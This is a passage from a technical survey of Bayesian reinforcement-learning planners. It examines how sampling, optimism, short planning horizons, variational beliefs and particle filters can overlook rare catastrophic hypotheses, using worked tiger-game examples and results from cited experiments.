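Arora and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the loss. If an action provides information but is never the best choice when the state is known, a planner that refuses to take it loses at least the value of the information minus the action's cost. They apply this to a tiger game in which the safe door gives a reward of 100, the tiger's door gives 0, and listening costs 1 and always reveals the tiger. By the QMDP formula, listening scores 99 and opening a door scores 50, so QMDP would listen. Arora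 and colleagues instead conclude that it would open a door at random, which is true of a planner that holds its belief fixed.

A related method, hindsight optimisation, also treats later chance events as known. In the two-door game it gives the same values as QMDP, because the tiger's position determines what happens at each door. In other problems it can be more optimistic. Suppose an agent may keep one of three items and must accept or reject each before seeing its value. The first is worth 0.6, and the other two are each worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Rejecting the first is worth 0.5, but a hindsight planner values it at 0.75, the expected value of the better later item. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) uses an example of this kind to prove that the total loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

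None of these methods restores a hypothesis that is missing from the sample. If QMDP works from a sample in which the tiger is always on the left, it values opening the right-hand door at 10 and listening at 9, so it opens the door.

### One sampled model against the full belief

*MCTS on model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for efficient learning* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) compared two planners that ran Monte Carlo tree search. The first drew a single state and model, assumed they were true, and used them for every simulation. The second used the whole belief through root sampling.

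The comparison covered three tasks in which the agent had to learn the rules while acting on incomplete observations:

- In a seven-by-seven grid, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding cells that are hard to leave.
- In an extended tiger problem, seven irrelevant yes-or-no features made the state space 128 times larger.
- In a collision task, the agent flew an aircraft past an obstacle that moved in an unknown way and was visible only through a noisy sensor.

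Planning on the full belief did better in all three problems. In the tiger problem, the planner with one sampled model failed completely because it always assumed it knew where the tiger was, opened the other door, and was wrong half the time. The difference was smallest in the grid, probably because the best route is similar in most of the models, so a wrong guess does little harm. This fits the value-of-information formula, which gives zero when the models agree on the best action.

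On the tiger problem, the only planner to reach a satisfactory solution combined the full belief with a factored model, which Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) describe in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*. In a factored model, the agent is uncertain about which features influence which others, and it can learn that most of them don't matter. A planner that used the full belief with an ordinary table of probabilities had too much to learn.

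The experiment is strong evidence that a planner with one model won't investigate. It is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because each door was equally likely to hide the tiger. A planner that drew even ten models would almost always have sampled both positions, but a sample of ten would leave out a hypothesis with 1% probability about 90% of the time.

### Planners that are optimistic on purpose

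Some planners are optimistic by design. Amin and colleagues describe methods based on "optimism in the face of uncertainty", which favour actions whose value is uncertain and could be high. As long as the agent survives its mistakes, it either gains from such an action or learns to avoid it.

*A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) applies this idea to sampled models. Its algorithm, BOSS (Best of Sampled Set), draws $K$ models from the belief and merges them into one. In the merged model, the agent chooses both an action and which of the $K$ models determines the result, so with $A$ ordinary actions it has $KA$ choices in every state. BOSS finds the best plan for the merged model and follows it, drawing new models whenever the agent has tried some action in some state a set number of times.

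In the two-door game, if at least one sampled model puts the tiger on the left, the merged model contains a version of the right door with a reward of 10. If another puts the tiger on the right, the same is true of the left door. With 500 models, there is a 99.3% chance that both doors look perfectly safe, although no single model makes them both safe. BOSS then opens one immediately, even though it has sampled the danger, because it uses the dangerous models only where they make an action look better. An ordinary planner that averages over the same 500 models would listen.

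In BOSS, unlike in an averaging planner, the number of models matters because at least one of them should be optimistic, meaning that its best achievable value is at least as high as the true model's. Asmuth and colleagues prove that sampling $K$ models, with $K$ on the order of $\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$, achieves this with probability at least $1-\delta$. If optimistic models have total probability at least $\delta/2$, all $K$ draws miss them with probability at most $(1-\delta/2)^K$, which is below $\delta/2$ for large enough $K$. If their total probability is smaller, the true model must be unusually good, which has probability at most $\delta/2$.

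The argument requires 146 models for 95% confidence at one state. The calculation is similar to the one for missed catastrophes, but here the samples must include a rare good model. It doesn't show that they will also include rare bad ones.

The experiments in the same paper used only five models, in a chain of five states where every reward was 0, 2 or 10. With the least informative prior, BOSS collected a total reward of 3,003 in 1,000 steps, and a greedy planner using the averaged model collected 3,078. With a prior that left only two unknown probabilities, BOSS collected 3,651 and the greedy planner 3,257. The best possible policy averaged 3,677. Optimism clearly helped with the second prior and made little difference with the first, but no optimistic mistake in this chain could lead to a severe loss.

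Castro and Precup, in *Smarter Sampling in Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, kept the optimistic merging but chose the number of models from the belief. For each action in each state, their method draws

$$K(s,a)=\max_{s'}\left\lceil\frac{\sigma^2_{(s,a)}(s')}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

models, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the agent's belief about the probability of reaching $s'$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the user sets. This saves computation when the agent is nearly certain. But the formula leaves out the size of the reward or loss. Suppose an environment has only two states, one good and one bad. Starting from the uniform prior that Castro and Precup used, an agent that has tried an action 49 times and always reached the good state expects the bad one with probability 0.01. The variance is then about 0.0002, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the method draws one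 model, whether the bad state costs 10 or 10,000.

Guez and colleagues tested a version of this planner, called SBOSS, with between 2 and 32 models. It performed worse with more models because it became too optimistic and explored too much. Adding a model to the merged set never lowers the value of the best plan, since the planner can ignore it, but adding another harmful model to an averaging planner lowers the estimate. Even at its best setting, SBOSS scored 671 in Dearden's maze, compared with 965 for BAMCP.

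An optimistic planner can still act cautiously if all its models miss a good option, and a small sample can miss good hypotheses as easily as bad ones. Castro and Precup also tested their methods in two mazes with penalty squares. BOSS and the simpler of their two methods appeared to settle on a "safe" policy with low returns, while the other method explored further and did better. BOSS used seven models in one maze and five in the other, and a possible explanation is that none of these models made the route past the penalties look worthwhile.

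Exploration bonuses are a simpler form of optimism, in which the planner adds an extra reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. In R-max, an early method that Amin and colleagues describe, the planner initially assumes that every action in every state earns the largest possible reward. In the two-door game, it would therefore start by assuming that both doors are certain to give a reward of 10.

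Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) is more moderate. It solves the averaged model and adds a bonus that depends on how often the agent has tried each action. The averaged model includes the tiger at its correct weight, so with a small bonus, an agent that can decline won't open the right door. But if the agent has heard one reassuring sound and could walk away for 0, a bonus of 8 for opening the untried door would outweigh that action's value of −7.81, and the agent would open it. The bonus rewards the agent for finding out what is behind the door, even though the game then ends before the agent can use the information.

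Guez and colleagues found that more planning time did not improve BEB's performance, and that BEB scored only 185 in the maze even with its best bonus. Their tasks had no losses, so too large a bonus could only waste time.

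## What does a short planning horizon leave out?

A planner can sample a dangerous hypothesis in exactly the right proportion and still ignore it, if the loss comes after the last step it simulates. A planner that cuts off its horizon after $D$ steps values each simulated future as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{D-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^D\,\hat V$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of everything after the planning horizon, which is sometimes set to zero. The plan ignores any later gains or losses that $\hat V$ omits. The agent takes too many risks if $\hat V$ omits the later losses from a trap, and explores too little if it omits the later benefits of information, although exploring less can protect the agent in a dangerous environment.

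### How much of the future lies beyond the cut

If an agent earns the same reward at every step, a fraction $\gamma^D$ of its discounted total comes after the first $D$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Guez and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 in their benchmark tasks. They compared BAMCP with other planners, including BFS3, a tree search whose depth they fixed at 15 steps in the two smaller tasks and 50 in the two larger ones. With constant rewards, about 46% of the discounted total lies beyond a depth of 15, and about 8% beyond a depth of 50.

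BFS3 keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each situation instead of counting rewards beyond the planning horizon as zero. In Dearden's maze, where the agent must travel a long way before earning any reward, the upper bounds stay too high until the search has covered the whole distance. BFS3 scored 241 there, compared with 965 for BAMCP.

BAMCP stops a simulation at the first depth $d$ where $\gamma^d R_{\max}$ falls below a chosen tolerance, and it counts everything later as zero. In a task with only rewards, zero is a pessimistic guess, but it is an optimistic one if a severe loss is possible. Suppose the largest reward is 10 and the tolerance is 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the simulation stops after 45 steps, when a loss of 10,000 would still have a discounted value of 994. Reducing that to below 1 takes 180 steps. In general, if the worst loss is 1,000 times $R_{\max}$,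 the same accuracy requires

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{-\ln 0.95} \approx 135$$

more steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, it requires about 690 more.

The extra 135 steps make every simulation accurate, but an accurate average over simulations needs fewer. If the hypothesis that contains the loss has a probability of 1%, the expected loss is only ten times the largest reward, so about 45 extra steps are enough. Users who know the size of the worst loss can make the horizon long enough by using that loss in the stopping rule in place of the largest reward.

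### A trap and a test

Suppose an agent earns 5 per step, for a total of 100 at a discount factor of 0.95. It can collect a one-time bonus of 0.7 now, but with a 1% chance of entering a trap where it earns nothing from the next step on. The expected loss from the trap is 1% of 95, or 0.95, so the Bayes-optimal agent declines the bonus. A planner that stops after $D$ steps and counts later rewards as zero estimates the loss at $0.95-0.95^D$, so it takes the bonus at any depth up to 27.

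The same agent can also give up one step's income to test a new way of working. The new way has a 10% chance of adding 4 per step from then on, the test has a 1% chance of leading into the trap, and otherwise nothing changes. On average, the improvement adds 7.6, the trap subtracts 0.95 and the lost income subtracts 5, for a net gain of 1.65.

| Steps planned | Future weight beyond the cut | Apparent cost of the trap | Apparent gain from the test |
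|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.18 | −3.77 |
| 15 | 46% | 0.49 | −1.59 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 0% | 0.95 | 1.65 |

With a depth of 15, the agent accepts the bonus and refuses the test. Refusing is a mistake given the agent's own beliefs, but it keeps the agent out of a trap that the Bayes-optimal agent would risk. If the real chance of the trap were 3% instead of 1%, the test would not be worth the risk, and the agent would be right to refuse it, even though it refused because of its short horizon.

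Replanning at each step sometimes corrects for a short horizon. Suppose an action today has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 twenty steps later. The discounted expected loss is about 36, and a planner with a depth of 15 leaves it out entirely. Six steps later, the loss falls within the planner's depth, and if the agent can still avoid it, replanning allows the agent to do so. The depth therefore has to cover the time between the agent's last chance to avoid the loss and the loss itself, which may be much shorter than the whole future.

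Replanning can also help a planner gather information. In the two-door game with the option to walk away, a planner that looks two actions ahead leaves immediately, because one reassuring sound isn't enough to make opening the door worthwhile. A planner that looks three actions ahead listens, because it can plan to listen twice and then open, which it values at 3.06. It replans after every sound and waits for a lead of three before opening, as the best policy does. Its expected return is about 4.4, compared with at least 5.1 for an exact planner, because it leaves too soon when the first sound is alarming.

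### Estimates learned without disasters

Many planners estimate the value of what happens beyond the horizon instead of setting it to zero. BAMCP estimates it with a rollout, whose default policy doesn't change in response to what the simulated agent has learned. The estimate therefore includes dangers beyond the edge of the search tree, but not the agent's ability to learn about and avoid them.

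Another option is to learn $\hat V$ from past experience, but this has the same problem if the experience contains no catastrophe. Suppose the future beyond the planning horizon includes a 1% chance of losing 10,000, and the learned estimate omits it. The estimate is then too high by 100, and the plan's estimated value is too high by $100\gamma^D$. This error is 46 at a depth of 15. At a depth of 50 it is 7.7, which is still nearly the whole reward for opening a safe door. The error shrinks as the depth grows, but at any fixed depth it can still be large if the loss is large enough.

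Drawing more models doesn't help, because a simulation in the dangerous model stops before the loss and receives the same final estimate as a simulation in a safe one. An agent's own history is also a biased source of data for this estimate, because an agent that is still running has never fallen into a fatal trap. To avoid the error, the estimate would have to depend on the agent's belief as well as its physical situation, and the estimate would have to be trained on data that includes simulated disasters.

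The closest experimental evidence comes from Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models on a fixed set of recorded data, draws one for each imagined future, and trains an agent with a memory to maximise its average return. Most methods of this kind penalise actions that the data doesn't cover, to prevent overestimates. NEUBAY uses long imagined futures instead of a penalty, so that the learned estimate at the end of each one counts for less.

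An imagined future ends early if the models disagree too much about the next step. In the standard version, the limit is the largest disagreement found in the data, and the futures often run for 64 to 512 steps. Ni and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which end the futures sooner. With the limit at the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the learned values were far above what the agent achieved.

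These overestimates arose from poor extrapolation, not from missing disasters, but the factor $\gamma^D$ applies to overestimates from either cause. The stopping rule may also be a weakness where disasters are possible. The models are likely to disagree when only one predicts a disaster, so the imagined future may end there, leaving the planner to rely on the learned estimate for the consequences. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back the uncertainty penalty in safety-critical uses.

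### Valuing information one step ahead

Some planners avoid a deep search by adding an estimate of the value of information to each action's score. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a paper that dates from 1999, sample a set of models, solve each one, and so obtain a range of possible values for every action. They then choose the action with the highest

$$E[q(a)] + \mathrm{VPI}(a)$$

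The first term is the action's average value. The second, the value of perfect information, is the average gain from learning the action's true value before choosing. There is a gain if the current favourite turns out worse than the runner-up, or if another action turns out better than the favourite.

This can go badly wrong when the only way to learn an action's value is to take it. Suppose an agent in the two-door game has heard one reassuring sound and must now open the right door or walk away. Opening is worth −7.81 on average. If the agent learned that the door was safe, it would gain 10, and the door is safe with probability 99.8%, so the value of perfect information is 9.98. Adding the two gives opening a score of 2.17, compared with 0 for walking away. The agent therefore opens the door, even though it can't get that information until after it has done so.

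Listening, however, gets no bonus. Its value is 9 under both models, so there is nothing to learn about listening itself, even though it is the action that reveals where the tiger is. The rule does choose listening when it is available, but only because the average value of 9 assumes, as QMDP does, that the agent will know the tiger's position afterward. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a one-step value may give a very limited view of what some actions can reveal.

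The bonus is an upper bound only on the one-step value of exploring an action, with no guarantee about information that takes several steps to gather or use. Dearden and colleagues call the full value of information the most challenging direction for future work.

They did test the method in mazes with a "trap", a square with a penalty of 10, compared with a reward of 1 for delivering a flag. Except with very few samples, their agents did better than a standard method that ignores uncertainty, because they stopped visiting the square after a few bad experiences. The agents were sensibly avoiding a known loss that they could survive, so the result isn't evidence about traps in the sense used here, where an agent can't recover from the first visit.

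### The information horizon

A planner has to track its belief only until it has identified the true model. After that, it has nothing left to learn and can follow the best policy for that model. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) defines the information horizon as the number of steps after which the agent is certain to have identified the true model, whatever happens and whatever policy it follows.

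The planner can stop tracking beliefs at the information horizon, when it has identified the model, and then use the value of the best policy for that model. Arumugam and Singh show that the resulting plan is exactly Bayes-optimal and takes less computation to find than one that tracks beliefs to the end. They assume that the true model is on a finite list of known models, and the user has to supply the information horizon.

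The guarantee is of little use for rare catastrophes, because the information horizon is infinite if even one policy can leave the agent uncertain. Staying away from a danger forever is such a policy if the agent then never finds out whether the danger was real. In the two-door game, an agent can walk away without learning anything, and no number of noisy sounds makes it completely certain.

Arumugam and Singh also propose rounding each belief to the nearest point in a finite set that includes certainty about each model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $H$ steps in total, the loss is at most

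$$4\delta(H-1)H^2$$

where $\delta$ is the largest distance that rounding can move a belief. For a ten-step game with the two-door payoffs, keeping this bound below 1 point requires a $\delta$ of about $3\times10^{-8}$. With $\delta=0.01$, the planner could round the 1% hypothesis down to zero before it starts.

They also remark that planners such as BAMCP implicitly assume an information horizon of about 1, meaning there is nothing to learn, though they leave the proof to future work. The remark seems right for the rollouts but too strong for the search tree, where BAMCP does account for the benefits of learning.

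### Long-horizon planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners can look much further ahead, but researchers have mostly tested them on tasks without rare, severe losses. Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets that cover simulated walking and running, a robotic hand that manipulates objects, and a four-legged robot in a maze. They describe no rare disaster in any of the datasets.

*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) reports large gains on two robot tasks. On one of them, MARS, its planner scored an average of 58.8 over 200 trials with one second of planning per step, compared with 20.9 for DESPOT and 6.7 for POMCP. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 trials has an 82% chance of not occurring in 200, so we can't tell from such averages how a planner handles one.

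In *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly. Their planner generates whole sequences of moves with a very fast route-finding program, then searches over those sequences instead of single moves. They tested it on seven simulated tasks, one of which allows up to 3,000 steps. In two navigation tasks, the reward is 800 for reaching the goal, −2,000 for entering a danger zone and −0.1 for each step. The table shows results from the two-dimensional maze, where the robot needs at least 100 moves to reach the goal. The last column is calculated from the published rewards, success rates and step counts.

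| Planner | Reached the goal | Average reward | Failures in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP, single moves | 0% | −80 | 0 |
| POMCP, sequences of moves | 0% | −857 | 12 |
| New planner, targets chosen uniformly | 80% | 594 | 0 |
| New planner, targets chosen by belief | 90% | 553 | 2 |

Ordinary POMCP used up all 800 steps without reaching the goal or a danger zone, probably because it couldn't look far enough ahead to find the reward. Giving it longer sequences of moves made it take more risks and perform much worse. The new planner did better than both. Of its two versions, the one that reached the goal more often also failed more often and earned less reward, although 30 runs are too few to be sure of the difference.

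The losses in these tasks are neither rare nor extreme. The penalty for failure is only 2.5 times the reward for success, and in a three-dimensional version with 100 obstacles, the new planner failed in about 7 of 30 runs.

The experiments also show that a longer horizon can leave time for too few simulations. In the maze, the version that chose targets by belief ran only about 43 simulations per decision. If each one drew a model independently, all 43 would miss a hypothesis with 1% probability 65% of the time. Liang and colleagues gave their planner one second to plan and found that performance fell when they made the search either shallower or deeper than a middle value. A planner on a fixed budget can therefore miss a delayed catastrophe by stopping each simulation too early or by running too few simulations to draw the dangerous model.

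## What happens to unlikely hypotheses when the belief itself is approximated?

The planners discussed so far drew their models from a correct belief. If one search missed the tiger on the right, the next could still draw it, because the belief still gave it the correct probability. But many agents can't store or update an exact belief, so they use a simpler substitute. Extra simulations won't correct a substitute that gives a dangerous hypothesis too little weight, and if that weight is zero, later warnings may not raise it.

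### What it costs to leave out a hypothesis

A variational belief is a simple distribution $q$, such as a bell curve, that a program adjusts to resemble the exact belief $p$. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_m q(m)\ln\frac{q(m)}{p(m)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_m p(m)\ln\frac{p(m)}{q(m)}$$

Both directions of the KL divergence are zero if the distributions are identical, and both are measured in nats. Variational methods normally minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ because it is an average over $q$, which is easy to sample from. An average over $p$ would require the exact belief, which these methods are designed to avoid computing.

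In practice, the program maximises a related quantity, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=E_{q}\big[\ln P(D\mid m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b_0)$$

Here $D$ is the data and $b_0$ is the belief before the data arrived. The first term favours hypotheses that explain the data, and the second penalises distance from $b_0$. The ELBO equals $\ln P(D)$ minus $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, so if the models are fixed, raising the ELBO lowers that divergence by the same amount.

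Neither direction of the divergence accounts for rewards. The table shows what happens in the two-door game if $q$ gives the tiger on the right less than its true weight of 1 in 100.

| Weight in $q$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ | Apparent value of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 | −90.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.014 | −0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 9.0 |
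| 0 | 0.010 | infinite | 10 |

In the usual direction, dropping the tiger hypothesis gives a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, whether the tiger's penalty is 10 or 10 million. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite if the tiger's weight is zero, but it stays below 1 nat until the weight falls to about $10^{-46}$.

With two hypotheses, a program could store the exact probability. Problems start when the approximate belief $q$ cannot match the shape of the exact belief $p$. Suppose a single number describes the environment, and $p$ has two bell-shaped peaks, each with a standard deviation of 1. Safe models lie around 0 with a total weight of 0.99, and dangerous ones lie around 10 with a total weight of 0.01. If the program has to fit a single bell curve by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, the best fit is almost exactly the safe peak.

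Under $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, the best fit matches the exact belief's mean of 0.1 and standard deviation of 1.41. It gives numbers above 5 a probability of about 1 in 3,900, whereas the exact belief gives them 1 in 100. With the payoffs of the two-door game, the agent would then value opening the door at 7.4. Reversing the divergence therefore isn't enough to restore the agent's caution, which requires a distribution that can have a second peak.

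### How VariBAD learns a belief

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, combined a variational belief with a policy trained on many related tasks. Such an agent does its planning in advance: training teaches it how to act under uncertainty, and afterwards it reacts without any search. VariBAD represents each task by a short list of numbers, $m$, and trains three neural networks:

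1. The agent acts in a task drawn from the training distribution.
2. After each step, an encoder reads all the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over $m$. This is the belief $q_t$.
3. A decoder takes a value of $m$ drawn from $q_t$ and tries to predict the transitions and rewards of the whole run, including those still to come.
4. Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO, with the previous belief $q_{t-1}$ in the place of $b_0$.
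5. A policy network receives the current state and the parameters of $q_t$, chooses an action, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the average return.

The decoder is needed only for training.

The bell curve is less dangerous here than it would be in a planner that drew models from it, because VariBAD's policy doesn't have to use $q_t$ as a set of probabilities. The policy learns what return tends to follow each encoder output. If 1% of the training tasks have the tiger on the right, opening the right-hand door at the start gives an average return of −90.1 in training, and the policy can learn to listen first even if the bell curve has no second peak.

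The policy can act correctly only if the encoder distinguishes histories that call for different actions. After two net reassuring sounds the agent should listen again, and after three it should open the door. But the chance of a tiger is tiny in both cases, so treating two sounds as three worsens the decoder's prediction of the next sound by only about a ten-millionth of a nat, and its prediction of what is behind the door by about 0.0003 nats. Training the encoder only to predict therefore does little to make it preserve the difference. Training it on the returns could help, but Zintgraf and colleagues found this usually unnecessary and left it out of their experiments.

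Training on sampled tasks is a separate source of error that would remain even if the belief were exact. A training run can include far more tasks than a planner can simulate before one decision. With 100,000 tasks, about 1,000 would have the tiger on the right. But a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be missing from 37% of such runs, and the agent wouldn't sample it after training.

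Rare tasks can also have too little influence when they do appear. If each update uses 16 tasks, 85% of updates include no task with the tiger behind the right-hand door, so they encourage the agent to open it. The other 15% discourage this much more strongly, so the average effect is correct. But many training procedures limit the size of an update. If the limit made all updates equally large, the average update would encourage the agent to open the door.

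In a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD searched almost as efficiently as the Bayes-optimal agent. From the third attempt on, it matched an agent that knew the goal's position, while an agent that acted on one sampled model at a time needed six attempts. In simulated walking and running tasks, VariBAD adapted within a single attempt. The grid's goal was equally likely to be in any permitted square, and an ordinary step carried a penalty of only 0.1, so the grid experiment had neither a rare hypothesis nor a severe loss. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that if the agent faces tasks outside the training distribution, its belief will be wrong and its policy won't be able to interpret the changed belief.

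### Tests of learned agents on risky tasks

The best evidence that training can produce Bayes-optimal behaviour comes from problems with known solutions. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, with a new hidden parameter drawn from a known prior. The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. Their internal states corresponded closely to the counts and averages that an exact agent would keep, though they seemed to store some redundant information.

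The prediction networks learned by minimising the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Averaged over the training tasks, this is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, where $p$ is the true distribution of outcomes and $q$ is the predicted one. The loss therefore heavily penalises a network for ruling out an event that occurs in training, but not for ruling out one that never occurs there. The bandit agents instead learned from their returns.

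Mikulik and colleagues say that their conclusion holds if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. Rare catastrophes make convergence harder because few training episodes contain them. The comparison might not reveal a failure to converge, because it used 500 episodes per task, too few to reliably include a 1-in-1,000 hypothesis. It also measured performance on the bandit tasks by average reward, which has the same weakness here as BAMCP's benchmark scores.

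Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, tested VariBAD on a set of tasks in which the agent has to reach a target quickly without falling into an abyss. It can cross a short, exposed bridge, where rain makes its movements unreliable, or take a longer and safer route. The amount of rain varies between tasks, and heavy rain is less common than light rain. The agent isn't told how heavy the rain is but can infer this from how it slips.

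VariBAD learned to take the short route and occasionally fell. Greenberg and colleagues also used two methods to train agents to maximise the average return over the worst 1% of tasks (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). These agents took the long route. The more efficient method, RoML, finds the tasks on which the agent does badly and presents them more often during training. Agents trained with RoML did better on the worst 1% of tasks and still had a competitive average return.

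VariBAD's falls could be consistent with Bayes-optimal behaviour, so they don't prove that it underweighted heavy rain. An agent that maximises its average return should accept an occasional fall if the time saved outweighs it. The two kinds of agent had different objectives, and the experiment doesn't compare either with an exact Bayes-optimal policy. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that Bayes-optimal agents respond only to the expected return, so an agent that gives extra weight to risk or to its own ignorance needs a different training method.

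Greenberg and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated robots whose bodies or goals varied between tasks. The table gives a running robot's average return over the worst 5% of tasks. CVaR-ML, the simpler method, discards all but the worst tasks in each batch.

| What varies | VariBAD | CVaR-ML | VariBAD with RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | −202 | −897 | −184 |
| Body mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 |
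| Mass, head size and damping | 835 | 76 | 935 |

RoML, which gives the agent more practice on the hard cases, improved the worst 5% in all 18 comparisons and slightly improved the overall average in five. CVaR-ML, which trains only on the hard cases, failed to learn the running tasks at all, possibly because it threw away so much of each batch.

RoML doesn't correct for the extra practice on hard tasks when it trains the policy, so the agent learns as if those tasks were more common than they are. That suits an agent meant to do well in bad cases, but its caution isn't weighted by how likely those cases are. RoML also needs a designer to describe the range of tasks and choose which ones to train on, so it can't find a danger that the description leaves out.

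### Why a lost particle doesn't come back

Another common substitute for the exact belief is a set of particles, each representing one possible state or model. After every action and observation, a particle filter simulates each particle one step forward, weights it by how well it predicted the observation, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. This duplicates particles that predict well, while the others tend to disappear.

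*Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers* (Dearden, Willeke and colleagues, 2004) describes how a particle filter can miss faults in a Mars rover. Faults are so unlikely that the filter may have no particle for one that has occurred, and it then treats that fault as impossible. This is dangerous because an action that is sensible for a healthy rover may be catastrophic for a damaged one.

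The loss is harder to reverse when the particles are models. A rover can develop a fault at any moment, so a healthy particle may become a faulty one in the next simulated step. In Bayes-adaptive planning, the true model never changes, and simulating a particle forward leaves its model as it was. Once the last particle for a model is gone, the basic filter cannot create another. Weighting doesn't help, because it only rescales the weights of the particles that remain.

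Suppose an agent in the two-door game tracks its belief with 500 particles, of which about five put the tiger on the right. After one reassuring sound, the filter has lost all of these particles in about 44% of cases, and after two, in about 87%. Now suppose the agent can't open a door yet and hears one reassuring sound followed by six alarming ones. The exact belief gives a 98% probability that the tiger is on the right, so opening that door has an expected value of about −9,800. If the filter lost its last dangerous particle after the first sound, its belief still puts the tiger on the left with certainty, and the planner still assigns a value of 10 to opening the right door.

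A planner that kept the exact belief and drew 500 fresh models from it would not have this problem. Its samples might miss the tiger after the reassuring sound, but almost all of them would include it after the alarms.

Silver and Veness's POMCP replenishes the particle set through reinvigoration, which adds new particles, for example by randomly altering existing ones. A small random change helps if the missing hypothesis resembles a surviving one. In the tiger problem, the change has to move the tiger from one room to the other, so the designer has to include that move among the permitted changes.

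Reinvigoration can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose the filter replaces 1% of its particles before every sound with new ones that are equally likely to place the tiger on either side. This lets the filter respond to alarms, but even after a long run of reassuring sounds, the replacements keep the average chance of a tiger on the right at about 1 in 930. At that probability, opening the right door is worth −0.8. If the planner assumes ordinary Bayesian updates, it calculates that one more reassuring sound will make the door safe enough to open, so it keeps listening for as long as the sounds stay reassuring.

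The replacements cause this error because they don't account for the agent's earlier observations. The agent could instead propose a change to a particle and accept or reject it based on how well the changed model explains the whole history. This gives the dangerous hypothesis its correct weight on average, but the agent has to store the history and do more computation for each particle.

### Choosing particles by risk

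In 2001, Thrun, Langford and Verma, in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, proposed a filter that takes the size of the loss into account. An ordinary filter aims to hold each state $x$ in proportion to its probability given the data $D$. Theirs aims for

$$\text{share of particles at } x \;\propto\; r(x)\,P(x\mid D)$$

where $r(x)$ is the risk of losing track of that state. The change to the algorithm is small. The first set of particles comes from the risk-weighted distribution, and after that the filter multiplies each particle's usual weight by $r(x_t)/r(x_{t-1})$, the risk of its new state divided by the risk of its old one.

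To calculate $r$, Thrun and colleagues assume the filter is either tracking the state well or has lost it. If it is tracking well, the controller chooses the action with the lowest expected future loss. If it has lost the state, the controller acts partly at random and partly in the worst possible way. A standard planning algorithm finds the expected future loss in each condition, and $r(x)$ is the difference between the two losses. A very bad state can therefore have a low $r$ if knowing about it would not help.

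In the two-door game, a version of this rule that assumes the worst possible action would assign a risk of 10,010 to the tiger being on the right, which is the difference in payoff between opening the wrong door and the correct one, and a risk of 110 to it being on the left. About 48% of the initial particles would then put the tiger on the right instead of 1%, so even a set of 32 would almost always include that hypothesis. To get the correct expected return, a planner must then divide each particle's weight by its risk. Otherwise, it will act as if the tiger had a nearly 50% chance of being on the right.

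Thrun and colleagues tested the filter with data from Pearl, a robot in a home for elderly people. The robot had to stay out of parts of a crowded dining room where it might hurt someone, and its sensors could detect obstacles at only one height. In the test, the filter tracked the robot's position accurately until the experimenters abruptly moved the robot elsewhere, and then had to estimate its new position. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

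| Measure | Ordinary filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings to recover at location A | 120 ± 13.7 | 89.3 ± 12.3 |
| Sensor readings to recover at location B | 301 ± 35.2 | 203 ± 37.6 |
| Sensor readings to recover at location C | 63.2 ± 6.2 | 53.2 ± 7.7 |
| Safety violations after a move | 96.1 ± 14.1 | 57.4 ± 10.3 |

All three locations were in high-risk areas, where the new filter keeps more particles, so faster recovery there is expected. The 40% drop in violations is more important. It came from a simple planner that considered only the robot's most likely position, and the amount of computation was practically unchanged. A planner that averaged over all the particles might have shown a larger or smaller drop.

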